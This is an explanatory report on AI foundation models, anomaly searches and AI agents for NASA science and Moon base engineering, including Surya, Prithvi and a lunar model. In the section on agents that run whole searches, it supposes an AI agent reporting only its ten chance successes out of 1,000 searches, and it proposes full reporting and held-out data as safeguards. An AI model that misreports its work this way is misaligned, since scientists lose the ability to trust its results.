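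It is hard to reduce false alarms without losing planets. The team gave the new version a map of neighbouring stars, because light from several stars often falls on the same TESS pixel. With the map, it was slightly better at rejecting dips that came from a neighbour, but it also gave lower scores to real planets.

Roth's team relied most heavily on people, and at least one person looked at every candidate it published, because the team found that AI still does worse than people on faint signals and borderline cases. The team confirmed one planet, which has about half the mass of Jupiter and orbits its star every five days. That candidate was already promising, so its confirmation is little evidence of whether the other 10,090 are planets. The team does not estimate how many of those are false.

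### Unusual objects in the Hubble archive

The best recent example of using an anomaly detector is a search of Hubble Space Telescope images, described in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts* (O'Ryan and Gómez, 2025). The two European Space Agency (ESA) researchers wanted to find more planet-forming discs seen edge-on, which look a little like hamburgers, and started with only three examples.

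The researchers trained a detector called AnomalyMatch on these and on ordinary images. It scored other images, and the researchers labelled some of the highest-scoring ones and trained it again. As they repeated this, they added other oddities that turned up, such as colliding galaxies. The final training set had 375 odd images, 1,025 ordinary ones and about 99,000 unlabelled ones.

AnomalyMatch then ranked all 99.6 million images in two and a half days, and the researchers inspected the top 5,000. Hubble's catalogue often splits one large galaxy into several entries, so only 1,339 remained after they removed repeats. O'Ryan classified these by eye and with the help of published research:

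- 629 were merging or interacting galaxies.
- 164 were "odd" galaxies, which looked distorted or irregular but did not belong to a more specific type.
- 140 were possible gravitational lenses, in which one galaxy's gravity bends the light of another behind it.
- 35 were "jellyfish" galaxies, which trail long streams of gas.
- 43 had shapes that O'Ryan could not classify at all.
- 163 were ordinary galaxies or other false alarms.

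The remaining objects belonged to 12 other groups, none with more than 39 members. Only two were edge-on planet-forming discs, the original target of the search, and astronomers already knew about both. The search found no new ones partly because Hubble has rarely photographed such discs through the filter used for these images.

NASA and ESA overstated the result when they publicised it in January 2026. ESA/Hubble's *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026) counts more than 1,300 "true anomalies", and NASA's *AI Unlocks Hundreds of Cosmic Anomalies in Hubble Archive* says the researchers confirmed them. Excluding the 163 false alarms leaves 1,176. Both agencies also say that more than 800 were new to the scientific literature, but about 100 of those were false alarms, which leaves between 700 and 750.

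That is still a lot of new objects from images that astronomers have had for years. But "confirmed" is too strong a word for most of them, because one expert classified them mainly by appearance. O'Ryan and Gómez describe the new lenses as candidates that need further observations or modelling.

About 88% of the 1,339 objects were really unusual, compared with under 1% of the flags in the calculation. The share is probably higher because the researchers looked only at the top 0.005% of the images and because merging galaxies are fairly common. They don't estimate how many oddities ranked lower, but they could do so by hiding some known oddities among the images and counting how many reach the top 5,000.

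The search needed so little computing that NASA could run similar ones without one of DOE's supercomputers. Training took less than four hours on a graphics processor, and ESA's system could read the Hubble images without downloading them. The slowest part was loading the images into memory.

### What people found in Voyager's data

NASA's Voyager 2 is the only spacecraft that has visited Uranus. When it flew past in 1986, it found belts of energetic electrons second in intensity only to Jupiter's, but very few of the other charged particles that planets normally collect from their moons and the solar wind. This had puzzled scientists ever since, according to the University of Michigan (2024), whose researcher Xianzhe Jia worked on a new analysis.

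Jamie Jasinski of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory led a team that re-examined Voyager 2's data on Uranus 38 years after the flyby. According to NASA, the team found that unusual space weather, of a kind that occurs only about 4% of the time, had squashed the planet's magnetic field in the days before the spacecraft arrived. Scientists had spent decades trying to explain measurements made under these rare conditions. The team did not use AI to make the discovery.

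The dataset from one brief flyby is tiny by modern standards, and scientists already knew the readings were strange. An anomaly detector would have flagged the readings without explaining them. Jasinski's team made progress by asking what had happened just before the flyby and working out how it would have affected the planet.

To improve on this, an AI system would have to suggest an explanation and find measurements that could test it. An agent might be able to do this by reading old papers and checking what else the spacecraft had recorded. Researchers could test such an agent on the Uranus puzzle, using only the data and papers available before 2024. Its language model would also have to be trained only on text from before then, because otherwise it might repeat the answer from its training data.

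### Agents that run a whole search

In the searches above, people designed each stage and decided what to do with the results. A team of AI agents, such as DOE's URSA, could take over much of this work, from choosing the data to drafting a request for telescope time.

The closest large example comes from biology. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. The search took nearly 20,000 agent-hours, about what one person works in ten years. In early October nobody yet knew what the system did.

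Whether the finding is original is disputed. In CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. According to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026), Anthropic said that Claude was not trained on users' conversations and that the company's biology team could not see them.

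Similar disputes could arise over NASA's archives. Astronomers have one advantage, because anyone can look up the position of a star or galaxy in published catalogues, as O'Ryan and Gómez did for their Hubble objects. But a catalogue does not include another team's unpublished candidates. DOE's working group recommends keeping records of serious runs. These would help show where an idea came from if they included the instructions people gave the agents and the files the agents read.

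Agents also make it easier to find patterns that are due to chance. If an agent runs 1,000 different searches on data that contain only noise, and each has a 1% chance of a false positive, about ten will appear to succeed. If the agent reports only those ten, it will seem very productive even though it has found nothing real.

To guard against this, the agent should report every search it tried, and the team should hold back some data for a final test. For example, the agent could look for planets in the first two years of Kepler observations and then check for them in the last two. A real planet on a short orbit would keep passing in front of its star on schedule, while a chance pattern would probably not continue.

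### The queue for confirmation

Faster searches are most useful when scientists can test what they find. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 US and UK scientists and found that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

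Astronomers were already finding candidate planets faster than they could confirm them before the latest searches. By March 2026 TESS had produced nearly 8,000 official candidates in almost eight years, and astronomers had confirmed 760 of them, or a little under 100 a year. Roth's team then added more than 10,000 candidates in one paper. If half of them are real, confirming those planets at the same rate would take more than 50 years.

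Many of the new candidates also orbit faint stars, which take more time to observe and require larger telescopes. The team took seven measurements with a 6.5-metre telescope to confirm its one planet, whose star is brighter than many on the list. DOE can give NASA computing time but not the extra telescope time astronomers need to confirm these candidates.

More computing could still shorten the queue by using data NASA already has. Roth's team searched each 27-day stretch of TESS observations separately and used only the first year. TESS has since observed much of the sky again. A team that combined the records could remove candidates whose dips did not return on time and predict the next dip more accurately for the rest. Astronomers could then save their telescope time for the most promising ones. For Genesis, this might be a better use of a supercomputer than making another long list of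 candidates.

Telescopes cannot observe a one-off event again. To confirm a strange flash that an AI model finds in a 20-year-old recording, scientists need archived data from another instrument that was observing the same place at the time. The times and positions in the two records must also be accurate enough to match.

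## AI models of the Sun, the Earth and the Moon

The government credits NASA with "fundamental expertise in developing foundation models" in the July challenge document. NASA and IBM have released foundation models of land images, the weather, the Sun and, in September 2026, the Moon. NASA's science data office plans one for each of the agency's science divisions, according to *From Orbits to Insights* by Farrell, Das and colleagues.

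NASA shares this expertise with IBM, though. The lunar model's technical paper, *Multimodal-Multiresolution Foundation Model for Lunar Remote Sensing* (Fraccaro, Nyirjesy and colleagues, 2026), has 22 authors. Eight list a NASA affiliation, seven work at IBM Research, and most of the others are at the University of Alabama in Huntsville. The team based the model on TerraMind, which IBM and the European Space Agency (ESA) had developed for images of the Earth. NASA contributes data and people who know what its instruments measure, which few AI companies have. But if IBM left, NASA would probably need another partner or more AI engineers.

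### How the models learn

Developers usually train a foundation model by hiding parts of the data and making the model predict them. For the lunar model, this works as follows:

1. The team cuts each image or map, which is 256 pixels across, into 256 small squares.
2. A separate program replaces each square with one of 15,360 codes, much as a paint chart replaces an exact shade with a number.
3. The model receives some of the squares, such as part of a photograph and part of a height map. Others, such as the slopes, stay hidden.
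4. For each hidden square, the model gives a probability to every possible code. Training penalises it for giving the right code a low probability.
5. The training program adjusts the model's weights (the numbers it uses in its calculations) to reduce the penalty, and repeats the process 150,000 times.

The penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the right code. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. To predict slopes reliably, the model has to learn how slopes follow from heights, a rule nobody programmed into it.

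Kevin Murphy explained on NASA's podcast episode *AI at NASA* (2026) that developers can adapt one of these models to find burn scars, farmland or buildings, whereas an older model built to find burn scars could find nothing else.

There are three common ways to adapt a model. Developers can adjust all its weights, freeze them and train only a new output layer, or add small adapters. An adapter leaves a block of weights W unchanged and adds a correction made from two thin matrices, B and A. Apart from a scaling factor:

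adapted weights = W + B × A

A 768 × 768 block of weights in the lunar model has 589,824 numbers, while its adapter has 2 × 768 × 16 = 24,576, about 4% as many. A university group can therefore often adapt a model that it could not afford to train from scratch.

### Adding a physical law

A model trained this way can still predict something physically impossible. Physics-informed training discourages this by penalising predictions that break a physical law. The penalty's weight, usually written λ (lambda), can determine which of two models performs better.

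Two hypothetical models, A and B, predict how water drains from a valley. Model A's predictions are closer to the river gauge readings, but they violate conservation of mass more because they include more water that has no source. Each model's total error is its data error plus its violation multiplied by a weight, λ. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Data error | Violation | Total if λ = 0 | Total if λ = 0.8 | Total if λ = 2 |
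|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4.4 | 8 |
| Model B | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.4 | 5 |

Training selects model A when λ is below 0.8 and model B when it is above 0.8. A very large λ can also make the model less accurate, because the law as written may be incomplete. If the developer forgot that water seeps underground, for example, the model would fit the flawed equation even where accurate gauge readings contradicted it.

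The White House promised physics-informed AI for NASA's archives, but neither the Sun model nor the lunar model was trained with a penalty for violating physical laws. Fraccaro and colleagues gave the lunar model heights and slopes as separate layers, so it had to learn the relationship between them from the data. This worked well for slopes, which can be calculated from heights. The method is weaker where data are sparse, because the model has few examples from which to learn the physical law.

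### How space weather affects satellites and crews

Space weather is one of the three areas named in the archive challenge. It often begins when the Sun releases a flare, a sudden burst of radiation, or throws out a huge cloud of magnetised gas. *Surya* (Roy, Schmude and colleagues, 2025) lists the effects: failures in satellite communications and GPS, damage to spacecraft electronics, dangerous currents in power grids, and higher radiation doses for astronauts and for passengers on flights near the poles.

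In March 1989 a solar storm cut power to about six million people in Quebec for around nine hours. In February 2022 SpaceX lost up to 40 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites after another storm heated the upper atmosphere and increased the drag on them.

Crews on the Moon are at greater risk from radiation storms than those on the International Space Station because the Earth's magnetic field does not protect them. One of the strongest storms of the space age came in August 1972, between the Apollo 16 and Apollo 17 missions. With some warning, astronauts could return to a shelter, and satellite operators could postpone a launch or switch off sensitive equipment.

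A solar flare's light takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, and the flare starts to affect radio as soon as that light arrives. By the time forecasters see a flare, it is too late to avoid these effects, so they have to predict flares from the state of the Sun beforehand. This is one of the tasks NASA and IBM intended Surya to perform.

### What Surya learned from

Surya, an AI model named after the Sanskrit word for the Sun, came out in August 2025. It has 366 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on data from NASA's Solar Dynamics Observatory, a satellite that has observed the Sun since 2010. Roy and colleagues assembled 257 terabytes of the satellite's data, less than 0.2% of NASA's 150 petabytes of data. For every 12-minute interval, the dataset has eight ultraviolet images and five maps of the Sun's magnetic field and surface motion, each 4,096 pixels across.

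The team gave Surya two sets of these pictures, taken an hour apart and with no parts hidden, and trained it to predict the set for the following hour. Later in training, Surya used its own predictions as input and forecast up to five hours ahead. Training reduced the average squared difference between the predicted pictures and the real ones.

A forecast that the Sun will look the same in an hour has an error of 0.594 on the team's scale. A tiny model that mainly learns the Sun's rotation cuts this to 0.338. Surya does better than both, but the flare test matters more because a model can evidently predict most of the next picture without learning anything about flares.

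### How good the flare forecasts are

Flares are rare, so the share of correct forecasts is a poor measure. Researchers often use the true skill statistic (TSS) instead:

TSS = hit rate − false-alarm rate

The hit rate is the share of flare periods that the model predicted. The false-alarm rate is the share of quiet periods in which it predicted a flare. Suppose strong flares occur on 100 days out of 1,000. A model that predicts 70 of them and raises 90 false alarms scores 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts a quiet day scores 0, even though it is right 90% of the time.

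Roy and colleagues adapted Surya to predict whether a strong flare would occur in the next 24 hours. It scored 0.436, against 0.358 for AlexNet and 0.018 for ResNet50, two older image models. Each model's hit and false-alarm rates can be calculated from this score and two others the team published. The table scales those rates to 1,000 test periods, about 106 of which would contain a strong flare.

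| Model | TSS | Flare periods predicted, of 106 | False alarms, in 894 quiet periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surya | 0.436 | About 48 | About 18 |
| AlexNet | 0.358 | About 43 | About 39 |
| ResNet50 | 0.018 | About 3 | About 12 |

Surya missed more than half of the flare periods. Most of its advantage over AlexNet came from raising fewer than half as many false alarms, which is useful because people start to ignore warnings that are often wrong. Developers could make Surya warn more readily, which would catch more flares but raise more false alarms. The right balance depends on the user. A missed flare could be dangerous for astronauts walking on the Moon, while a satellite operator might lose a day's work to each false alarm.

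The comparison also somewhat favours Surya, because AlexNet dates from 2012 and ResNet50 from 2015, and ResNet50 predicted so few flares that it had hardly learned the task. The team did not compare Surya with the official US flare forecasts, and it described these models as proofs of concept, not ready for operational use.

The team reserved data from the current solar cycle, which began in December 2019, for later tests. The data include the storm of May 2024, the strongest in about 20 years. Comparing Surya with the official forecasts over this period would provide much better evidence than the 2025 results.

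### Where simpler solar models do as well

Surya's results on other tasks are mixed. When it forecast the speed of the solar wind four days ahead, its typical error was about 76 kilometres per second, compared with 94 for ResNet50. That was about 15% lower than the error of 89 from repeating the speed recorded 27 days earlier, about one rotation of the Sun.

But several published models have errors of only 61 to 71. Roy and colleagues call the comparison unfair because these models also use recent measurements of the wind speed. It is unfair as a test of how much a model can learn from pictures, but the measurements are available every hour, so forecasters have good reason to use them. The models were also tested on different dates, so small differences between their errors mean little.

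Surya's outlines of active regions, the magnetically complex areas where flares often start, matched the reference outlines better than a standard model's did, although the team trained fewer than half as many parameters. Surya also estimated the Sun's extreme ultraviolet light about as accurately as the model now in operational use, which needs data from several more instruments. This could be valuable if one of those instruments failed.

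### What DOE could add to solar forecasts

Surya's forecast pictures are blurry, partly because the team trained it to minimise squared error. Suppose a flare of brightness 10 will appear in one of two equally likely places. If the model picks one, its squared error is either 0 or 10² + 10² = 200, which averages 100. If it predicts a brightness of 5 in both places, the error is always 5² + 5² = 50, so training favours two faint patches over one sharp flare.

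A model that produces many possible futures could avoid this and give a probability for each. The team tried one such method, which gave sharper pictures but sometimes left blocky errors. Training and running these models takes more computing power, so time on a supercomputer like Frontier would help.

Faster processors alone might not be enough to train solar models that forecast further ahead. The team could have trained Surya to forecast 24 hours ahead, but its processors were already waiting for data. Roy and colleagues concluded that future solar models will need investment in moving data as much as in computing. To help with this, DOE would have to give NASA fast storage close to the processors, with the solar archive already on it.

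The Sun produced only about 50 flares of the strongest class, X, in the solar cycle that ended in 2019, and more computing power cannot add to that record. DOE could simulate more eruptions to train Surya, which might help with rare cases, but the model would also learn any mistakes in the simulation.

Some measurements are missing altogether. The Solar Dynamics Observatory cannot see the far side of the Sun. The disturbance a gas cloud causes on Earth also partly depends on the direction of the cloud's magnetic field. Scientists usually learn this direction only when the cloud passes spacecraft about 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, often less than an hour before it arrives.

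A physics penalty would raise a similar problem. Magnetic field lines never begin or end, and developers could penalise a model for breaking this law. But checking it requires the field at several heights, and the satellite maps the field only near the Sun's visible surface. The developers would have to make Surya predict the field higher up, where there are no direct measurements to check the predictions against.

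### Prithvi's models of the land

Prithvi, named after the Sanskrit word for the Earth, is NASA and IBM's longest-running family of models. They planned its first land model to track deforestation and natural disasters, according to Digital Watch's *NASA and IBM will work together*. They trained it on the harmonised Landsat and Sentinel-2 images that NASA already produces. Released in 2023, it was the first open-source foundation model built with NASA, according to Clark University's *IBM and NASA Open Source Largest Geospatial AI Foundation Model*.

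The original Prithvi-EO model had about 100 million parameters and learned from images of the United States. Prithvi-EO-2.0 followed in December 2024, with up to 600 million parameters and 4.2 million training samples from around the world. Both learned by filling in hidden parts of a series of images of the same place. Researchers have adapted them to map floods, burn scars and crops. The developers reported that version 2.0 scored about 8% higher than the original across a range of tasks.

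Whether Prithvi outperforms conventional models is less clear. PANGAEA, a benchmark published by university researchers in 2024, compared the original Prithvi and other foundation models with a U-Net, a conventional image model trained from scratch for each task. The foundation models did not consistently outperform the U-Net, which was slightly better than Prithvi at mapping both floods and burn scars.

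PANGAEA's main test kept the foundation models' weights frozen, which may have put those models at a disadvantage. In Fraccaro and colleagues' test on large lunar craters, the lunar model performed best when the team adapted its weights and worst when the team froze them. PANGAEA's main results also predate Prithvi 2.0. Still, an agency with thousands of labelled flood images might do just as well with a U-Net. Prithvi makes more sense where labels are scarce, or where one group wants to use the same model for many tasks.

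IBM, which developed Prithvi with NASA, also helped build a competing model, TerraMind. NASA and IBM used TerraMind's design for their lunar model because it is good at combining different kinds of data, according to IBM Research's *A rough guide for going back to the Moon*.

DOE could help train a successor to Prithvi-EO-2.0 that learns from radar images, including NISAR's, as well as ordinary ones. The team trained Prithvi-EO-2.0 on a supercomputer in Germany, so a regular allocation of computing time at a US centre would be useful. Even with NISAR's images, if a flash flood drains away between two NISAR passes and cloud hides it from the other satellites, NASA will have no image of it for a model to analyse.

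### Prithvi's model of the weather

In 2024 NASA and IBM released Prithvi WxC, a weather and climate model with 2.3 billion parameters. It was trained on 160 variables, such as temperature, wind and humidity, from MERRA-2, NASA's reconstruction of the world's weather since 1980. It was trained to fill in hidden data and to forecast at the same time.

DOE's Oak Ridge laboratory contributed to Prithvi WxC, so NASA and DOE had already worked together on a foundation model before Genesis. Neither agency mentioned this collaboration in the challenge text.

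Rival models have a stronger record than Prithvi WxC in everyday forecasting. In 2023 Google DeepMind's GraphCast, trained on the European counterpart of MERRA-2, beat the leading European physics-based forecast on about 90% of the measures in its developers' tests. Prithvi WxC's developers wanted a model that researchers could adapt to many jobs, such as adding local detail to coarse climate maps or estimating small atmospheric waves that climate models cannot show. It should therefore be judged mainly on those jobs, though for each one there may be a specialised model that does as well.

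DOE has already trained much larger models. Oak Ridge's ORBIT, also from 2024, had up to 113 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Prithvi WxC. It ran on Frontier and was trained mainly on climate simulations, not NASA's observations. Together, DOE and NASA could train a model of that size on both simulations and observations.

A model with more parameters would still have the same weather record to learn from. A once-a-century storm has a 1% chance of hitting a given place each year, so the chance that a 45-year record for that place contains no such storm is 0.99^45, or about 64%. A model can learn from similar storms elsewhere, but mountains and coastlines make each place different. MERRA-2 is also too coarse for some purposes. Its grid squares are roughly 50 kilometres across, which can be too large to show a single thunderstorm.

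### The lunar model and Artemis

NASA announced the lunar model on 10 September 2026 in *NASA, IBM Launch AI Foundation Model for Lunar Science* (NASA, 2026), describing it as a way to change how researchers analyse the Moon's surface. The model is timely for Artemis, NASA's programme to return astronauts to the Moon. *NASA and IBM made an AI model for exploring the Moon* (Bonifacic, 2026) notes that the Artemis II crew had flown past the Moon in April. A NASA podcast episode released on 1 December, *How Machine Learning Helps Build Moon Maps*, presents foundation models as part of the preparation for Artemis.

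According to IBM Research, NASA chose three uses to begin with:

- mapping small craters, which could help planners choose safe landing sites
- studying irregular mare patches, volcanic features that may be much younger than the rest of the Moon's lava plains
- looking for ice near the poles, which could supply crews with water, oxygen and fuel

The training data come from NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter, GRAIL and Lunar Prospector missions and Japan's Kaguya. They include photographs, radar data and measurements of height, temperature, minerals, gravity and hydrogen. The team produced almost two million sets of matching map tiles, about half at 100 metres per pixel and half at one metre.

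The Moon has no air to scatter sunlight, so the same crater can look completely different at noon and in the evening. The team therefore gave the model the angles of the Sun and the camera for every tile, so that it did not have to infer them from the shadows.

The close-up tiles cover only a small part of the Moon. Each is 512 metres across, so a million of them would cover at most 262,000 square kilometres, or about 0.7% of the surface. Many overlap, which makes the area covered smaller. The tiles come from 1,095 photographs, mostly of places that already have detailed height maps.

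### What the lunar results show

Fraccaro and colleagues compared the lunar model with general image models trained on everyday photographs. The table shows the results for the best version of each. For craters and volcanic patches, a higher score is better, and 1 is perfect. For ice, a lower error is better.

| Task | Lunar model | Best general model | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craters at 100 metres per pixel | 0.258 | 0.242 | Yes |
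| Craters at one metre per pixel | 0.154 | 0.155 | No |
| Outlines of volcanic patches | 0.571 | 0.569 | No |
| Map of likely ice (error) | 0.029 | 0.038 | Yes |

The crater result at 100 metres is the most convincing. The lunar model did better with half the labelled images than any general model did with all of them. But landing planners need to find craters a few metres wide. At that scale, all the models scored poorly, partly because some test images were blurred, and the lunar model was no better than the others. The volcanic test had only ten images, too few to reliably distinguish good models from very good ones.

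In its press release, IBM (2026) made some of these gains sound larger. The company said the lunar model beat SwinV2-B, one of the strongest general models, by nearly 19% at finding large craters "using just half the training data", and Live Science's *Powerful new AI model will map the moon's surface in more detail* repeated the comparison. Both models had half the data in that test, and the 19% applies only to a strict measure of how precisely they located each crater. The gain on the overall score was about 10%, or 5% when SwinV2-B had all the data and the lunar model had half.

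Error on the ice map fell by 22% when the team adjusted all the model's weights, and by about 12% when it used lightweight adapters. IBM Research gave the 22% figure just after praising adapters, but the figure is correct only for the version with all the weights adjusted.

A more basic problem with the ice test is that its map was calculated, not drawn from ice that anyone has found. Earlier researchers produced it from eight layers of data, including temperature, slope and permanent shadow, using rules based on expert knowledge. The lunar model learned to reproduce the map from the same eight layers, which the original rules would do without error. With three layers, the model did as well as one rival did with eight. The test shows that the model can combine different kinds of data, but not that it can find ice.

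This comparison left out three other lunar models. *Moonstone* (2026) and *LunarFM* (2026) appeared in July, two months before NASA and IBM's model, and *Luniris* (2026) followed in November. Moonstone combines data from five missions and includes a benchmark for lunar models. All four models have yet to be run on the same tests, so it is not known whether NASA and IBM's is the best.

### What more computing would do for the Moon

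The final training run for the lunar model took 1,100 processor-hours, or less than three days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Preparing the data and training the programs that turn images into codes took extra time, but the total was still small by DOE's standards, and NASA did not need a supercomputer.

DOE could help with experiments that Fraccaro and colleagues have not yet run. They do not know how much the lighting angles or the mixture of scales contributed to the results. To find out, they would have to retrain the model without each one. They also reduced most of the temperature, radar and mineral maps to one average per tile, and a larger model could use the full maps. A supercomputer could also run the slow simulations that scientists use to sharpen maps of the Moon's temperature.

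The model is too inaccurate for astronauts to rely on when working out where they are. When the team asked it to locate a photograph, its latitude and longitude were often wrong by tens of degrees. It could also draw the shape of a landscape correctly but put the whole area at the wrong height. Live Science reported that the researchers described the model as an aid to recognising patterns, not a replacement for physical measurements.

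The missing measurements for ice are underground. Satellites can detect hydrogen and very cold ground, which are only indirect signs of ice, and the hydrogen maps are too coarse to show a single small crater. A rover with a drill, such as NASA's VIPER, could check a few of the places the model rates as likely to hold ice. It should also drill in some the model rates as unlikely to, so that scientists can estimate how much ice the model misses.

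## Designing and qualifying space systems faster

One of NASA's two Genesis challenges, "Ensuring American Space Superiority", is about building spacecraft, including those that land on the Moon. According to the Department of Energy's *Ensuring American Space Superiority*, NASA has to develop many closely connected systems at once, faster than its usual methods allow. Each system also has to pass qualification, the tests and analysis that show a design will work in flight.

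The AI tools would search large numbers of possible designs, model how the parts of a system affect each other, and find new ways to simulate, test and qualify space systems. The text names a Moon base as one use and also mentions propulsion, processors and flight calculations. NASA would supply data, experience and engineering problems, and DOE would supply computing, data and AI methods.

The challenge is the last of nine in the list's national security group, and those near it are more specific. In the weapon design challenge in DOE's July document, AI would turn requirements into simulation set-ups, choose the most informative tests and sort the results for experts. The goal is to cut development "from years to months". Engineers do much the same jobs for a lunar lander, so NASA could borrow these methods if DOE can separate them from classified work. The text on nuclear materials lists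 aerospace among the civilian industries that could copy its approach to faster qualification.

### The order behind the title

The title is the same as that of Executive Order 14369, which Trump signed on 18 December 2025, the day Jared Isaacman took office at NASA. The official text, the Federal Register's *Ensuring American Space Superiority* (2025), sets three dates for the Moon:

- Americans return by 2028, through the Artemis programme.
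- The "initial elements" of a permanent outpost are in place by 2030.
- A nuclear reactor for the lunar surface is ready for launch by 2030.

The headline of Breaking Defense's *New Trump space policy sets 2028 deadline for Moon base* (2025) gives the wrong year for the base, though the article also includes the correct date, 2030. The space policy order also covers missile defence, commercial space and weather forecasting, but not AI. Michael Kratsios coordinates both the order and the Genesis Mission, which may be why the article is on the Genesis list.

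The dates are ambitious. NASA first aimed to land Artemis astronauts in 2024, but by the time Trump signed the order the date had slipped to 2027 and was in doubt again, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Ensure U.S. Space Superiority* (2025). In November 2026, Dinner reported in *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts* that NASA was planning a base for astronauts by 2032. The 2032 date is compatible with the order, because the first elements could be robots and power equipment.

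Trump also told NASA to identify, within 90 days, any major space programme more than 30% over cost or behind schedule. The Genesis challenge has no numerical target, but NASA could use that review as a baseline and report whether AI shortened the delays.

### Whether "superiority" suits a civilian agency

"Space superiority" is normally a military term. The Space Force uses it to mean enough control of space that US forces can operate when and where they choose, while an adversary cannot. The challenge text comes close to this meaning when it promises "unmatched freedom of action". It also calls space "more contested". NASA's press release leaves out that phrase and describes space only as more crowded and dynamic.

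The law that created NASA in 1958 supports the critics. It dedicates US space activities to peaceful purposes for the benefit of all humankind, and makes the Defense Department responsible for weapons and military operations. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis argues that Trump's policy also needs practical safety rules that all countries support. Those rules are harder to negotiate when the US declares superiority as its goal, and NASA wants foreign partners for its Moon base.

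Some critics see the word as part of a wider shift. NASA Watch reported that the White House had asked the country's top military officer who should run NASA. It also quoted an August 2025 order in which Trump cited national security to exclude agencies from the law on federal unions.

The government uses "superiority" more broadly. In the order, Trump calls it "a measure of national vision and willpower", and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches a New Age of American Space Achievement* (2025) describes a policy for leading in exploration, security and commerce together. In *Trump's New Executive Order on Space Has the Right Stuff*, Garretson (2026) praised Trump for covering NASA, the Commerce Department and the military in one document. A practical reason for doing so is that hostile interference or debris could endanger astronauts as well as military satellites. Under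 the 1958 law, NASA is also expected to share discoveries of military value with defence agencies.

The word suits the order better than the challenge. The challenge does not require NASA to build a weapon or defend a satellite, and most of its text would fit under a title such as "Building Space Systems Faster". The label would matter if it affected who could see the work. For instance, a European company building part of the Moon base might not get access to design tools that came from a US weapons laboratory.

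### Why Moon base systems are hard to design together

NASA plans to build the base near the lunar south pole in three phases. The launch, landing and cargo figures below come from NASA's *Moon Base User's Guide* (2026).

| Phase | Launches | Landings | Cargo delivered | Average per landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 21 | About 4,000 kg | 190 kg |
| 2 | 27 | 24 | About 60,000 kg | 2,500 kg |
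| 3 | 29 | 28 | About 150,000 kg | 5,400 kg |

Companies, universities and foreign space agencies will build different parts. The vehicles for early Artemis missions carry their own power, but NASA's *Moon to Mars Architecture Update* (2025) explains that longer stays will need shared power, communications and deliveries. Sharing saves weight, but a change to one system can then force changes to many others.

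Power is a good example. Near the pole the Sun stays low on the horizon, so hills cast long shadows. One of NASA's targets for phase 1 is to demonstrate 5 kilowatts of power and survival through at least 120 hours of darkness. A habitat that used 5 kilowatts throughout would need:

5 kilowatts × 120 hours = 600 kilowatt-hours

If its batteries stored 150 watt-hours per kilogram, they would weigh 4 tonnes. This is in line with NASA's *Integrated Lunar Power Strategy Considerations* (2025), which estimates that lithium-ion batteries would make up more than a quarter of a 15-tonne habitat's mass.

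Now suppose scientists want to move the habitat closer to possible ice, where it would need 180 hours of energy storage. The batteries would then weigh 6 tonnes. The extra 2 tonnes would fill one of the cargo landers NASA wants for phase 1, or NASA would have to cut the same mass from the habitat's other equipment.

The longer darkness also affects heating. Engineers could add insulation to save power at night, but the habitat would then lose less heat through its walls in sunlight and might need larger radiators. If the new site were behind a ridge, it would have no direct radio link to Earth. NASA would have to add a relay, which would need power and heat through the same long night.

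A nuclear reactor works in the dark, so it could replace many of the batteries. But NASA would have to land it before the habitat, place it far enough from the habitat to protect the crew from radiation, and connect the two with a long cable. A delay to the reactor would then also delay the habitat.

Even the 180-hour figure is harder to work out than it looks, because a short sunny spell may not fully recharge the habitat's storage. Suppose a site has 100 hours of darkness, then enough sun to restore 20 hours of charge, then 60 more hours of darkness. The habitat would need 140 hours of storage, although the longest dark period is 100 hours.

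Shatel Bhakta, the principal systems engineer for the Moon Base Program, said in July that terrain, light, power and landing limits could force NASA to spread habitats across the surface. In NASA's *Building the Moon Base* (2026), he advised dealing "with the interfaces", the points where systems connect. If every builder uses the same plug and voltage, one team can redesign its battery without asking the others to change their systems, although a heavier battery may still need a bigger lander.

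AI could help most here, by recalculating the whole chain each time a team changes its part. It would need a model of every part, but companies may not want to share their designs. A company could instead give NASA a surrogate model that predicts, say, how much power its lander uses without revealing how the lander works.

### An AI-assisted design cycle

Suppose engineers can vary ten things about the habitat, such as battery size, insulation thickness and radiator area, and each has ten possible settings. The number of designs is:

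10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10 billion

If a full simulation of one design took an hour, simulating them all would take 1.1 million years. Running 10,000 simulations at a time would still take 114 years. With a surrogate model, the team could search far more of these designs:

1. **Requirements.** Engineers state what the habitat must do in terms a program can check, such as surviving 180 hours of darkness and weighing less than 15 tonnes. They have to be thorough. If nobody specifies that astronauts must be able to reach the batteries, the program may put them behind a wall.
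2. **Candidate designs.** A program proposes 1,000 designs spread across the range of settings.
3. **Surrogate model.** The team runs the full simulation on all 1,000 and trains a surrogate on the results. If the surrogate needs a thousandth of a second per design, 100 processors can score all 10 billion in about 28 hours.
4. **Full simulation.** The team simulates the best few dozen properly, adds the results to the training data and repeats the search.
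5. **Physical test.** Technicians build the most promising design, or its riskiest parts, and test it in vacuum, heat, cold and vibration. If the results differ from the simulation, the engineers correct the simulation.
6. **Approval.** The people responsible for safety and performance review the evidence and either accept the design or send it back.

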